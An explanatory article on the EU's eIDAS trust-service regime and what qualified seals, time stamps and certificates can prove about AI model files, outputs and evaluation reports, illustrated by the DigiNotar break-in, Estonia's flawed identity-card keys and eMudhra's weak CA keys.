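# What qualified trust service regimes teach about attesting AI model identity and outputs

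## What a qualified trust service is and what it vouches for

Trust services are electronic services that give people grounds to rely on a digital document. They create and check signatures, put an organisation's seal on a file, or record the time at which a file existed. In the European Union, they are governed by Regulation 910/2014, known as eIDAS (electronic identification, authentication and trust services), which has applied since 2016 and was extended in 2024. A provider may offer a "qualified" service only after an accredited auditor has examined the provider and a national supervisory body has approved it. Courts in every member state must then give the results a fixed legal weight. The version in force is the consolidated text of 18 October 2024, according to *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) on EUR-Lex, the Union's official law database.

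Developers and users of AI systems also usually have to take another party's word for where a model, an answer, a test score or a possibly AI-generated picture came from. Signatures could replace some of that trust. How much depends on what a signature proves, which is easiest to see from the arithmetic.

### Hashes, key pairs and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A toy version numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26 and adds up the numbers for the letters in a message, so "OK" gives 15 + 11 = 26 and "NO" gives 14 + 15 = 29. This is a bad hash function because "KO" also gives 26, so a cheat could swap one message for the other unnoticed. SHA-256, a common real hash function, produces a 256-bit number. Any change to the file changes that number unpredictably, and no one knows a practical way to find two files with the same number.

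A key pair consists of a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking. Suppose a company called Example Labs picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33. It publishes 33 and the exponent 3 as its public key, and keeps the exponent 7 secret as its private key. The exponents fit together because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). To sign "OK", the company raises the hash to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

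$26^7 \bmod 33 = 5$

The signature is 5. Anyone who has the public key can check it by raising 5 to the power 3:

$5^3 \bmod 33 = 125 \bmod 33 = 26$

The result, 26, is the hash of "OK", so the signature is good. If someone changes the message to "NO", the hash becomes 29 and the check fails. A forger would need the 7, and anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work it out. Real keys for this method, called RSA, commonly use a number with more than six hundred digits, which no one can split in practice.

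The check shows that someone holding the private key signed "OK", but not who that person is. A certificate is a short statement that the public key (33, 3) belongs to Example Labs between two dates, signed by a certificate authority (CA) with its own private key. To rely on the certificate, the reader needs the CA's public key and a reason to trust it, so another body may vouch for the CA. The chain must end at a key that the reader's software already holds and accepts without further proof.

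Under eIDAS the chain stops at the European Commission. Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Contract*, trace it link by link, because they want programs on the Ethereum blockchain to carry a company's legal identity. For Example Labs it would run like this:

1. The Commission signs a List of Trusted Lists, which points to the official list of each member state.
2. The national list names the approved provider and contains the certificate for its service.
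3. The provider checks the identity of Example Labs and signs a certificate for the company's public key.
4. Example Labs signs the file.

Vaziry and colleagues distinguish verification from validation. Verification is the arithmetic above. Validation is the wider job of checking the chain, the dates, the policy and whether the authority has revoked the certificate (withdrawn it early), so a signature can pass verification and still fail validation. For qualified signatures, the European Commission lists four main steps: confirming that the data is intact, that the certificate is valid, that the certificate is qualified, and that the signature came from a qualified device.

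### The services eIDAS covers

The regulation defines trust services by a closed list. The list has fourteen entries, from issuing certificates to keeping electronic ledgers, in Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's copy of the text marked up with amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. None of them covers testing whether a signed document is accurate. The table gives the main services and the legal effect of the qualified form, from the consolidated text on EUR-Lex.

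| Service | What it does | Effect when qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | A natural person signs data | Equivalent to a handwritten signature (Article 25) |
| Electronic seal | Ties data to an organisation | Presumption that the data is intact and its origin correct (Article 35) |
| Time stamp | Ties data to a date and time | Presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data intact (Article 41) |
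| Registered delivery | Records sending and receipt | Presumption covering content, sender, addressee and times (Article 43) |
| Website certificate | Links a website to the person or organisation behind it | Browsers must recognise it and display the identity (Article 45) |
| Attestation of attributes | Vouches for a characteristic, right or permission | Same effect as a lawfully issued paper attestation (Article 45b) |
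| Archiving | Keeps documents legible and unchanged | Presumption of integrity and origin while in the archive (Article 45i) |
| Ledger | Records entries in sequence | Presumption that their order is accurate and their content intact (Article 45k) |

Attestations, archiving and ledgers are the additions of 2024.

Signatures and seals use the same mathematics, but only a natural person can sign, and only a legal person, such as a company or a public body, can seal. The European Commission's *eIDAS* page compares the seal to a traditional business stamp. An AI developer vouching for its own files would therefore normally seal them.

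Electronic signatures and seals both come in three levels. An ordinary ("simple") electronic signature is any data a person uses to sign, and a name typed under an email may be enough. An advanced signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, be able to identify them, be created with something they control (in practice a private key), and make any later change to the data detectable. An advanced seal must meet nearly the same conditions, but a signatory must have "sole control" of the key, while an organisation needs only control. This allows several employees, or an automated system, to apply a company's seal.

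A qualified signature or seal is an advanced one for which the signer's certificate comes from a qualified trust service provider (QTSP) and the private key is stored in a certified device that resists copying. The device can be a smartcard or a USB stick. It can also be remote, with the provider holding the key and the customer sending the signing command over the network.

### What the law adds

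Under Articles 25, 35 and 41, no court may reject a signature, seal or time stamp solely because it is electronic or not qualified. Qualified status changes who has to persuade the judge.

Suppose a customer brings a sealed data sheet to court, and Example Labs denies that the sheet is genuine. If the seal is qualified, the court presumes that the sheet came from Example Labs and is unaltered, and the company must bring evidence to the contrary. With only an advanced seal, the customer has to make the case, perhaps by paying an expert to explain keys and certificates. Article 35 sets no standard for the evidence needed to overturn the presumption, so national courts must set one.

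Under Article 25, a qualified signature has the legal effect of a handwritten one, and national law decides what that effect is. A seal is evidence of origin and has no such equivalence. National law also decides whether a seal binds the company to a contract, because the regulation does not change the rules on the conclusion and validity of contracts.

Under Article 13, a trust service provider is liable for damage that it causes, intentionally or negligently, by failing to meet its obligations under the regulation. Someone suing a non-qualified provider has to prove the intent or negligence. With a qualified provider, the law presumes it, and the provider avoids liability only by proving that the damage occurred without either. A provider is not liable for losses from using a service beyond its restrictions if it told its customers about those restrictions in advance and third parties could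 recognise them. Member states must also be able to fine a company that infringes the regulation, and the maximum fine must be at least €5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The obligations behind that liability concern the provider's own work. A provider breaches them if it issues Example Labs' certificate to an impostor without a proper identity check. If the real Example Labs seals a false data sheet and a buyer loses money because of it, the buyer has a complaint against Example Labs, not the provider.

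### Supervisory bodies and trusted lists

Each member state designates a supervisory body for trust services. A company that wants qualified status sends this body a conformity assessment report from an audit by an accredited assessor. The supervisory body does its own check, in principle within three months, and grants or refuses the status. The provider may start offering the qualified service only once the national trusted list shows it as qualified. It must then pay for a new audit at least every 24 months and report any significant breach within 24 hours. The supervisory body can order the provider to fix a problem and can withdraw its status if it doesn't.

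Supervisory bodies report security incidents to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 44 incidents from 24 countries, against 63 the year before, when six more countries reported. System failures caused 28, human error 10 and malicious actions 6. All six malicious incidents affected signature services. Half of the supervisory bodies reported no incidents, which could mean a quiet year or a high bar for what counts as significant. ENISA anonymises the data it publishes, so outsiders cannot tell which. In one case, credentials for qualified signatures leaked, after which the affected certificates were revoked and the users were warned. Until a revocation takes effect, a thief with such credentials can make signatures that pass every check in the chain.

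Trusted lists put the supervisory body's decision in a form that software can use. Each country publishes a signed, machine-readable list, and a program that validates a signature downloads the list and looks up the provider. *Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)*, a status page of the Portuguese government's signature validator, shows that as of 21 September 2026 the validator had loaded edition 394 of the Commission's list, which the Commission signed on 10 September, and then the national lists. The Federal Network Agency signed Germany's list, and the national bank operates Poland's.

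The page shows that the Commission's own signing certificate comes from DigitalSign, a commercial CA in Portugal, so the chain alone cannot justify trusting the top list. Software therefore holds a set of accepted Commission certificates in advance and follows "pivot" lists that record changes to the set. Vaziry and colleagues compare such starting points to the collections of root certificates that browsers ship with, where people choose the certificates and programs trust them from then on. The page also shows that the hash accompanying the Dutch list did not match the validator's copy, though the list's signature passed. An out-of-date hash file would explain the mismatch. A bare hash is weak evidence because its worth depends on who published it and whether they kept it current.

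Certyneo's *eIDAS adoption across the 27 European Union member states* gives 266 qualified providers and 2,391 qualified services as of 1 May 2026, with the most providers in Spain (57) and Italy (39). Certyneo is a vendor that compiled the numbers from the official lists, and the totals are best taken as approximate, especially for services, because those counts depend on how each country fills in its list. Tyche Institute's *Where eIDAS 2.0 puts remote signing on the map* (2026) covers one new type of service, the management of remote signing devices. By mid-June 2026 it had found 114 entries from only 35 providers in ten countries. Italy had 78 of the entries, while Germany, France and Spain had none yet.

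### Providers outside the Union

Most of the best-known AI developers are not European, so it matters whether the regime extends beyond the Union. Article 14 lets the Union treat a foreign provider's services as equivalent to qualified ones through an implementing act of the Commission or an international agreement. The foreign providers must meet the requirements that bind European ones, and their country must publish a trusted list.

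So far the Commission has built something more modest, a separate list for third countries. Biometric Update's *eIDAS Dashboard evolving to meet Europe’s broad digital ID ambitions* describes the list as starting with Moldova and Ukraine. In November 2026 the European Commission's *EU and Egypt bring Partnership forward by advancing cooperation on electronic signatures* announced that Egypt would be the first country outside Europe to join. European software can validate signatures from listed countries, and these signatures meet the requirements of the advanced level, but they do not get the presumptions that come with a qualified seal. A member state can go further on its own. From 2026 Latvia treats Ukrainian qualified signatures as equal to handwritten ones, and Digital State UA's *Ukrainian Electronic Signatures Gain Full Legal Validity in Latvia* calls it the first country to do so.

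Article 14 concerns where the provider is established, though, not the customer. Article 24 requires a qualified provider to verify the identity of whoever receives a certificate, but it does not require the recipient to be based in the Union. On that reading, an American developer that can prove its identity could buy a qualified seal certificate from a Spanish provider, and Article 35 would apply to what it sealed.

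### What the presumptions cover

According to a recital to the Commission's rules on validation, also on EUR-Lex, these signatures and seals, once validated, assure the integrity and authenticity of the data and add certainty about the signer's identity. They do not show that the data is true. If Example Labs seals the sentence "our model scored 90 per cent" when the model scored 70, the seal is still valid, and the full presumption still holds that the sentence came from Example Labs and that no one has changed it since.

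Such a seal still helps the person whom the statement misled, because Example Labs can hardly deny having made the statement, which becomes evidence against the company. A seal makes a lie easier to trace to the liar, which may deter some lies, but a reader with no other information learns nothing from it about whether the score is right.

Under Article 41, a court presumes that data with a qualified time stamp existed at the stated time, but the data may be much older, because anyone can stamp an old file today. A stamp or seal also doesn't show that a document is the only one of its kind. A company could seal two contradictory reports on the same morning, and both seals would be valid. A qualified ledger comes closer to showing that a document is unique, because the law presumes that the order of its entries is accurate, but it doesn't cover anything that nobody entered.

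Under the definition in Article 3, a website certificate only links a website to the person or organisation that received the certificate. A dishonest shop with a registered company behind it can meet that definition. Official descriptions sometimes overstate what the certificate proves. On its eIDAS page, the European Commission tells businesses that website certificates prove to customers that a site is "trustworthy and reliable".

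Attestations of attributes are the exception, because the provider does vouch for a fact. To attest that someone holds a medical licence, a qualified provider must first verify it, for instance with a method that gives a high level of confidence and that an assessment body has confirmed. The definition of an attribute covers attributes of "an object" as well as a person, and a model file is arguably an object. However, the duty to verify in Article 24 refers to attributes of the person or organisation that receives the attestation, and the article doesn't explain how a provider would confirm a property of software.

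### Four claims about AI systems

A signature might support four claims about AI. They differ in who is in a position to sign and in how fully knowing who signed answers the reader's question.

The simplest case concerns released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish them for anyone to download, often through third-party websites. The claim is that a given file is the model the developer released, and the developer would sign it, most naturally with a seal over the hash of the files. Someone about to run the model wants to know that the copy is identical to the original and that the original came from the named company, which are the two things Article 35 covers. They would still have to trust the developer about whether the model is safe and was trained as described.

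When a model runs behind an online service, the customer sees its answers but never the model file. The operator could seal every answer, which would firmly prove that the answer came from the operator. But the customer would still have only the operator's word that it ran the model it charges for and not a cheaper substitute. Some processors can also issue a signed report of the software they are running, a technique called remote attestation. The key then belongs to the chip or its maker, and a signature made with it is not a qualified seal just because it is cryptographically valid.

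An evaluation result is the score a model gets in a test of its abilities or safety. The signer would be whoever ran the test, which may be the developer, a contractor or a public institute. The tester's seal protects the score against later editing, including by a developer that dislikes it, and a qualified time stamp shows that the report existed by a certain date. Neither shows which version of the model the tester examined, whether that version is the one now on sale, whether the tester followed its own method, or whether other runs with worse scores went unpublished. If the report answers these questions, the seal protects the answers against later editing too, but the reader still has to judge the tester.

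The last claim is that a piece of content, such as an image or a recording, came from an AI system. The company that operates the generator is the obvious signer, since it knows what its system produced. Makers of cameras and editing software can also sign, to support the opposite claim. A viewer who finds a valid signature learns which company made the statement about the image. Much of what people see will have no signature, and then the viewer learns nothing, because the image may come from an old camera, from a generator that does not sign, or from someone who removed the signature. People also have reasons to lie, whether to pass off a generated picture as a photograph or to dismiss a real photograph as generated.

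## DigiNotar, 2011: a qualified certificate authority is broken into

A signature can be trusted only if the certificate authority (CA) behind it issues certificates only to the people and organisations they name. That condition failed in the summer of 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries and by then belonged to the American security company VASCO. DigiNotar sold website certificates, which browsers check before they treat a connection as secure. It also issued qualified certificates under the 1999 EU directive that eIDAS later replaced, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's public key infrastructure.

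*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest account of the break-in. It is the final report of Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011 and that later worked for the interior ministry. The team copied the disks of 265 systems. Some of its evidence came from machines that the intruder had controlled, so the team treats several of its numbers as minimums.

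### Five weeks inside

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June. The servers that issued certificates had no direct connection to the internet and stood in a room that staff could enter only with a hand scan and a PIN. But the intruder reached them on 1 July through other machines on the company's network. The intruder first tried to issue certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July, issuing 283 that day, 124 on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July, 531 in total. The certificates carried names such as google.com, skype.com and www.cia.gov, and the names of rival certificate authorities.

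DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, when a routine test found that the certificates issued did not match the office records. Staff had only just repaired the test. They began revoking the fraudulent certificates at once, but the last 124 were issued the following day.

*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), lists three rounds of revocation, of 128, 129 and 75 certificates, the last on 27 July. The total, 332, matches the number of rogue certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from DigiNotar's databases. Another 199 had left traces in the logs but no certificate on file. A certificate authority revokes a certificate by its serial number, so DigiNotar could not revoke certificates it could not find. One of the 199 was valid for every Google address ending in google.com, including Gmail.

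### The interception in Iran

Any CA on a browser's list can vouch for any website, and ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* put the number of such CAs at about 600. A break-in at a small Dutch company could therefore expose people in Iran. Someone diverted their traffic from Google to other servers, and the rogue certificate made those servers look genuine. Whoever ran the servers could read users' messages, capture the cookies that kept them logged in, and use their mailboxes to reset passwords for other services.

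Many browsers check with the CA whether a certificate is still good, but DigiNotar's status server returned "good" for any serial number the company had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of. This was standard behaviour at the time. Between 30 July and 29 August the server returned "good" for the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses. About 95 per cent of the requests came from Iran, and most of the addresses that Fox-IT sampled outside Iran belonged to proxies and similar relays. The number of people affected is uncertain, since a household or an office may share one address, one person may use several, and some old browsers did not make the check. Hoogstraaten and colleagues noted that only data from Google could show whether anyone had used the captured logins.

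The interception was discovered because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the issuers that Google's own sites used, a technique called pinning. Chrome rejected the DigiNotar certificate, and on 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted the browser's warning on a Google support forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. From 1 September its status server returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the office records.

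### Why the qualified and government certificates fell too

All the rogue certificates that Fox-IT identified came from two of the eight CA servers, and neither handled qualified or government certificates. The government's certificates were also formally separate because they chained to a root key of the Dutch state, not DigiNotar's own. The government's computer emergency team, Govcert, relied on this separation. According to a Mozilla statement quoted on the bug-tracking site Launchpad, the Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt these certificates when it blocked DigiNotar's others in Firefox. Mozilla agreed, and the government withdrew the request a few days later.

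The separation did not extend to the machines. One server issued both the qualified and the government certificates, and the intruder had administrator rights on it from 1 July. According to Prins, all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single user name and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak.

DigiNotar kept its CAs' private keys in a hardware security module, a device built to stop them being copied. An employee had to activate a key with a smartcard before the device would sign with it. Once a key was active, the intruder could use it without stealing it, because the device would sign what a CA server sent. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had used the cards. Some servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, so their keys had certainly been active. The company could say for only one CA, which served card payments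 in shops, that the smartcard had been in a vault throughout.

It is unknown whether the intruder forged any qualified certificates. Prins found no proof of it, and the logs on that server showed no deletions. But the server held two serial numbers that matched no known certificate, which could have come from a software fault or a forgery. A widely cited summary that a contributor named Peter posted to a cryptography mailing list goes further than Fox-IT's evidence by stating as fact that the attacker issued qualified and government certificates.

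### Why no certificate could be relied on

The CA software's logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering. Investigators could therefore find signs of forgery in the logs but could not use them to rule it out. The hardware security module kept its own log only briefly and erased it whenever the device was switched off. The manufacturer recommended copying that log to a separate server, which DigiNotar had not done.

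Fox-IT recognised the rogue certificates by their strange names. A forged certificate for an ordinary Dutch firm would not have stood out. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that they could not match to any log entry or certificate.

Worse, the CA software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as an existing one. Suppose Example Labs, the invented company from the previous section, had bought a certificate from DigiNotar in March 2011, with the serial number 1001. In July the intruder could have issued another in the company's name with the same number and dates. Only the public key and its identifier would differ. A customer who had never seen the company's real key could not tell which certificate was genuine, and revoking number 1001 would cancel both.

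Most of DigiNotar's certificates were probably genuine, but the company could not show which ones. The technical standard for certificates requires revoking everything a compromised CA has issued, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that this requirement applied to every DigiNotar CA except the one for card payments.

### Who knew, and when

From 19 July to 29 August, DigiNotar told only the security firm it had consulted about the incident. The firm reported on 27 July that the intruder had reached at least one CA server. The next day, DigiNotar learned that someone in Iran had checked the status of a rogue certificate. Even so, its staff believed at the end of July that they had contained the incident.

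Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives DigiNotar's failure to tell Mozilla about fraudulent certificates as a reason for removing the company permanently. DigiNotar had revoked the certificates six weeks earlier, and some of them were for Mozilla's own site for browser extensions.

The Dutch government heard about the incident from its German counterpart on 29 August. According to the *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis* by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), DigiNotar assured Govcert the next morning that only its own-brand certificates were affected. That same day, VASCO's *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011) told investors that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules and that an external audit had concluded in July that every fraudulent certificate was revoked. On 31 August an interior ministry official declared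 the government's login system, DigiD, safe, saying that the state's certificates followed a separate path. A month later a member of parliament quoted this statement in a debate (Tweede Kamer, 2011) and asked how the official could have missed the warning signs.

These assurances relied on DigiNotar's own assessment of a network it no longer controlled. They lasted until the afternoon of 2 September, when Fox-IT told DigiNotar and Govcert that it could not rule out forged government certificates. At about 1 a.m. on 3 September, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, withdrew the government's trust in DigiNotar at a press conference and announced that the state was taking over its operations. VASCO's board had agreed to this by telephone. The government wanted to keep the certificate systems running while users moved to other providers. It also feared that browser makers would otherwise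 reject every certificate under the Dutch state's root, whoever had issued it.

### The cost of withdrawing trust

DigiNotar's certificates secured websites and also links between computers. Officials did not know at first which services depended on them, so they asked each organisation to check its own. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* relays press reports that the government could not guarantee the security of its own websites and told citizens to go back to pen and paper. DigiD was safe to use again by 6 September.

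Microsoft planned an update for that day that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. Dutch ministers and officials worried that it would cut off payments and other traffic between machines, and asked for a delay. Microsoft made the update optional in the Netherlands and postponed the automatic version by a week. This gave organisations time to replace their certificates, but the computers of Dutch users who did not install the update continued to accept DigiNotar certificates after the government had stopped trusting the company.

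Lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace after 8 September, and on 12 September about 29 per cent of the smaller municipalities were not ready. The government sent seven teams of specialists to help them. The tax administration blocked Microsoft's automatic update by hand to gain time. Peter's summary says 58,000 certificates had to be replaced, but no investigation confirms that figure.

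DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. Its qualified and government certificates were not formally revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the minister's announcement, so software that checked only revocation status would have accepted them in the meantime. The bankruptcy also shows the limit of making a provider liable for its mistakes. eIDAS now requires qualified providers to hold sufficient funds or insurance to cover liability claims.

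Oversight had not caught the weaknesses. ENISA points out that an auditor had examined DigiNotar every year against the European standards for certificate authorities. *The After-effects of the DigiNotar Crisis* (Jager, 2018) reports that the Dutch Safety Board judged the supervision of PKIoverheid irresponsible because it relied too much on trust and too little on regular audits.

### The duty to report a breach

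VASCO's claim that DigiNotar had followed the rules had some basis. ENISA noted at the time that European law required only telecommunications companies to report security breaches. In 2014 eIDAS extended the duty to trust service providers. Its Article 19 gave them 24 hours to tell the supervisory body about a significant breach, and required them to tell affected customers as well.

The NIS2 directive of 2022, the EU's general cybersecurity law, deleted Article 19 of eIDAS with effect from 18 October 2024 and replaced it with its own reporting rules. NIS2 covers trust service providers of any size and, in the main, medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors such as energy and health. Under its Article 23, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification normally within 72 hours, and a final report within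 a month of that notification. Trust service providers have only 24 hours for the fuller notification if the incident affects their trust services. Because NIS2 is a directive, it binds companies through national laws, and most member states missed the deadline for passing them. The 2024 amendments to eIDAS added a directly applicable duty in Article 24, which requires a qualified provider to inform the supervisory body and identifiable affected individuals within 24 hours, and the public too if the supervisory body asks.

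Under such a rule, a report on 20 July 2011 would have come two weeks before the mass interception began on 4 August, early enough for browser makers to block DigiNotar. The rule would not have helped during the month when the intruder was inside and nobody had noticed. A prompt report is also limited to what the company knows, and DigiNotar believed it had the problem under control.

### Certificate Transparency

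A second remedy does not depend on the CA noticing anything. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response to the attacks of 2011, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the first specification in 2013. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a website certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to several public logs.
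2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the receipts into the finished certificate. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate without enough of them.
4. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates in their names.

Chrome has required this of all new public certificates since 2018, Apple followed the same year, and Firefox did so in 2025.

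The logs are built so that their operators cannot quietly rewrite them. Take a log with four certificates. The operator hashes each one to get $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, then hashes them in pairs, and finally hashes the two results together:

$\text{root} = H(H(a,b),\, H(c,d))$

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only $d$ and $H(a,b)$. Anyone who has the certificate can compute $c$, then $H(c,d)$, then the root, and compare it with the published one. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that the log under a newer root still contains everything under an older one, and it fails if the operator has deleted or altered an entry.

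If browsers had enforced this in July 2011, the Google certificate would have failed without receipts in every such browser, not just in Chrome. With receipts, it would have appeared in a public list where Google could find it within a day or so. Even a forged certificate that copied a real one's serial number would show up, because its different public key makes it a separate entry.

The system exposes a wrongly issued certificate but does not stop anyone from issuing it. Someone has to spot the certificate in the log, and then the CA has to revoke it or the browser makers have to block it. The log does not show whether an entry is rogue, since only Example Labs knows whether it asked for a certificate in its name. A dishonest operator could also show different versions of a log to different people, which is why browsers require receipts from more than one log and why outsiders need to compare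 the roots they see.

It also covers only website certificates. eIDAS requires a qualified provider to keep an up-to-date database of the certificates it issues, including those for signatures and seals, but the provider holds that database itself. Publishing every signature certificate would reveal the names of private individuals. That objection is much weaker for seals, which belong to organisations.

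### One issuer for many AI developers

Suppose a single qualified provider issued the seal certificates for thirty AI developers, and an intruder took it over as thoroughly as DigiNotar. The intruder could obtain a certificate in the name of Example Labs and use it to seal an altered model file or an invented evaluation report. The seal would pass customers' checks. Once the break-in became known, customers would have reason to doubt even the genuine seals of all thirty developers, because they could not tell real certificates from forged ones by the certificates alone.

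A dishonest developer could also exploit the breach. If Example Labs had sealed a false safety report before the break-in, it could now claim that the intruder had made the report. A court would still start by presuming that the report came from Example Labs, but the break-in at the issuer would help the company challenge that presumption.

Spreading developers across many issuers would limit the damage from each breach and make it easier to drop a bad issuer. Browser makers could abandon DigiNotar partly because it was small on the web, with some 700 public website certificates by Peter's count. Comodo, a CA with roughly a quarter of the world market, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011 and stayed in business, and ENISA suggested that CAs of that size might be too large to fail. But if any issuer can vouch for any developer, adding issuers also gives attackers more places to break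 into. Software that checks model files could prevent this by pinning, which means carrying a list of the issuer each developer uses, as Chrome did for Google's sites. That is manageable for a few dozen large developers, but probably not for the many thousands of people who publish models.

Pinning does not help when the intruder is inside the pinned issuer, so someone else has to hold the records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues advised CAs to keep vital logs on separate systems, if necessary behind a one-way gateway. For AI attestations, an organisation that the issuer does not control would need to record every certificate issued and the hash of every file sealed. Logs of model signatures already work partly on this principle. After a breach, Example Labs could then point to entries that predate the break-in and identify a seal it had never made. A time stamp from a different provider would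 serve the same purpose for a single document, and would help to keep old signatures valid after their issuer fails. Entries from the weeks when the intruder was active would remain in doubt unless Example Labs had kept its own list of what it signed.

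## Estonia's identity cards, 2017, and eMudhra, 2026: weak keys that passed certification

The intruder at DigiNotar had to break into the company before misusing its keys. A forger doesn't need to break in if the private key is easy to work out from the public one, which every certificate contains. A secure signature therefore requires a private key chosen at random from a range too large to search. In Estonia in 2017 and at the Indian company eMudhra in 2026, the keys lacked that randomness from the start. Estonia's chips had a high-grade security certification, and eMudhra says its keys passed two independent audits.

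### A shortcut inside a certified chip

Every Estonian identity card has a chip that holds a private key for signing. The card is a qualified device under eIDAS. Estonians use it to sign contracts, medical prescriptions and company filings, and they use a second key on the chip to log in to public services.

The keys on Estonia's cards in 2017 were RSA keys, each built from two secret primes. Searching for large random primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon, the German company that made the chip, used a shortcut that built primes to a fixed pattern. In a simplified example, there are 168 primes below 1,000, but only four of them end in 01 (101, 401, 601 and 701). If a chip used only those four, anyone who knew the pattern could try them all. Infineon's pattern was much harder to spot and left far too many primes to try one by one, but it revealed enough about each prime for a known mathematical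 method to recover the rest.

Matúš Nemec, Marek Sýs and colleagues described the flaw, which became known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). They had been studying large collections of public keys for traces of the software that produced them, and Infineon's keys stood out. They estimated that recovering a 2,048-bit private key, the length used on the Estonian cards, would take one processor core less than 100 years in the worst case. Doing the same work on rented machines would cost tens of thousands of dollars per key. They could tell almost instantly from the public key alone whether a chip had used the shortcut.

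Infineon's chips were certified at EAL5+, on a scale of 1 to 7, under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories examine a product against its maker's security claims. These evaluations mainly test whether a chip does what its design specifies and whether it resists physical probing. The method for finding primes was confidential, so few cryptographers outside the company and its evaluators could have examined it. The chips did keep their private keys from being copied, but this didn't prevent the attack, which needed only the public key.

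### How Estonia kept its signatures working

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but the Estonian authorities learned of it only on 30 August, from the researchers. On 5 September the government announced that the flaw affected about 750,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. Later official counts are closer to 800,000.

The government delayed cancelling the certificates because nobody had published the attack, each card would have been expensive to break, and cancellation would have locked doctors and officials out of their systems. Meanwhile, it closed the public directory of card certificates so that nobody could collect the keys in bulk, and its contractors looked for a repair. The chip could also generate elliptic-curve keys, which the attack did not affect, so cardholders could replace their keys and certificates online or at a police office and keep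 the card.

The researchers presented the full method at a conference at the turn of October and November. From midnight on 3 November, the government suspended the certificates of some 760,000 cards. The old keys could no longer make valid signatures, but cardholders could still update their cards to get them working again. For the first few days only about 35,000 people, such as doctors, could use the update service, which had been struggling with demand. Others could sign with Mobile-ID, which keeps its key on a phone's SIM card and has the same legal force.

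At the end of March 2018, seven months after the first warning, Estonia revoked the certificates that nobody had updated. By then people had updated roughly half a million cards. Most of the rest belonged to people who never used them electronically, and nobody has reported a forged signature.

Estonia managed this because the card already had a sound second algorithm and a second signing system was already in use. The state also accepted that, for two months, courts would have to treat a signature from a flawed card as equal to a handwritten one, although it knew that someone with enough money could forge one. Under the 2024 amendments to eIDAS, certification of a signing device now lasts at most five years, and only if a vulnerability assessment takes place every two years. If an assessment finds a weakness and the maker does not fix it, the certification ends.

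### Eight keys below 256

eMudhra is a listed company in Bengaluru. The government's Controller of Certifying Authorities licenses it to issue digital signature certificates under India's Information Technology Act 2000, as eMudhra sets out in its practice statement. It also sold website certificates worldwide under the brand emSign. Browser makers accepted it in 2018, and MK, in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list*, reports that its credentials from government digital programmes in India helped it get there.

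A CA normally keeps its root key offline and uses it to certify a few intermediate keys, which do the daily issuing. On 30 April 2025 eMudhra created eight intermediate keys, six for website certificates and two for code signing, which lets an operating system identify a program's publisher. In May another CA, Sectigo, cross-signed all eight by issuing its own certificates for the same keys. Software could then trace each key to either eMudhra's root or Sectigo's.

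The keys were elliptic-curve keys on a standard curve called P-384, which Estonia had also chosen for its repaired cards. A private key of this type is a number $d$, and the public key is a point on the curve:

$Q = d \times G$

Here $G$ is a starting point that everyone shares, and the multiplication means adding $G$ to itself $d$ times by the curve's rules. Computing $Q$ from $d$ is quick. Nobody knows a practical way to recover $d$ from $Q$ if $d$ is a random 384-bit number, because there are about $2^{384}$ candidates, a 116-digit number.

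Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, found that all eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, and one of them was 4. He recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second. A working random number generator would produce a number that small about once in $2^{376}$ attempts, so chance cannot explain eight of them. The certificates still looked normal, because a public key made from a tiny number is a valid point on the curve. Helme points out that such keys pass every format check, and that the weakness shows up only when someone tries small numbers.

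On 17 October 2026 a researcher known only as Wayne reported the keys to the browser makers. According to the explainer site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), he proved he could use them by signing "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. All eight signatures were mathematically valid, although eMudhra had made none of them.

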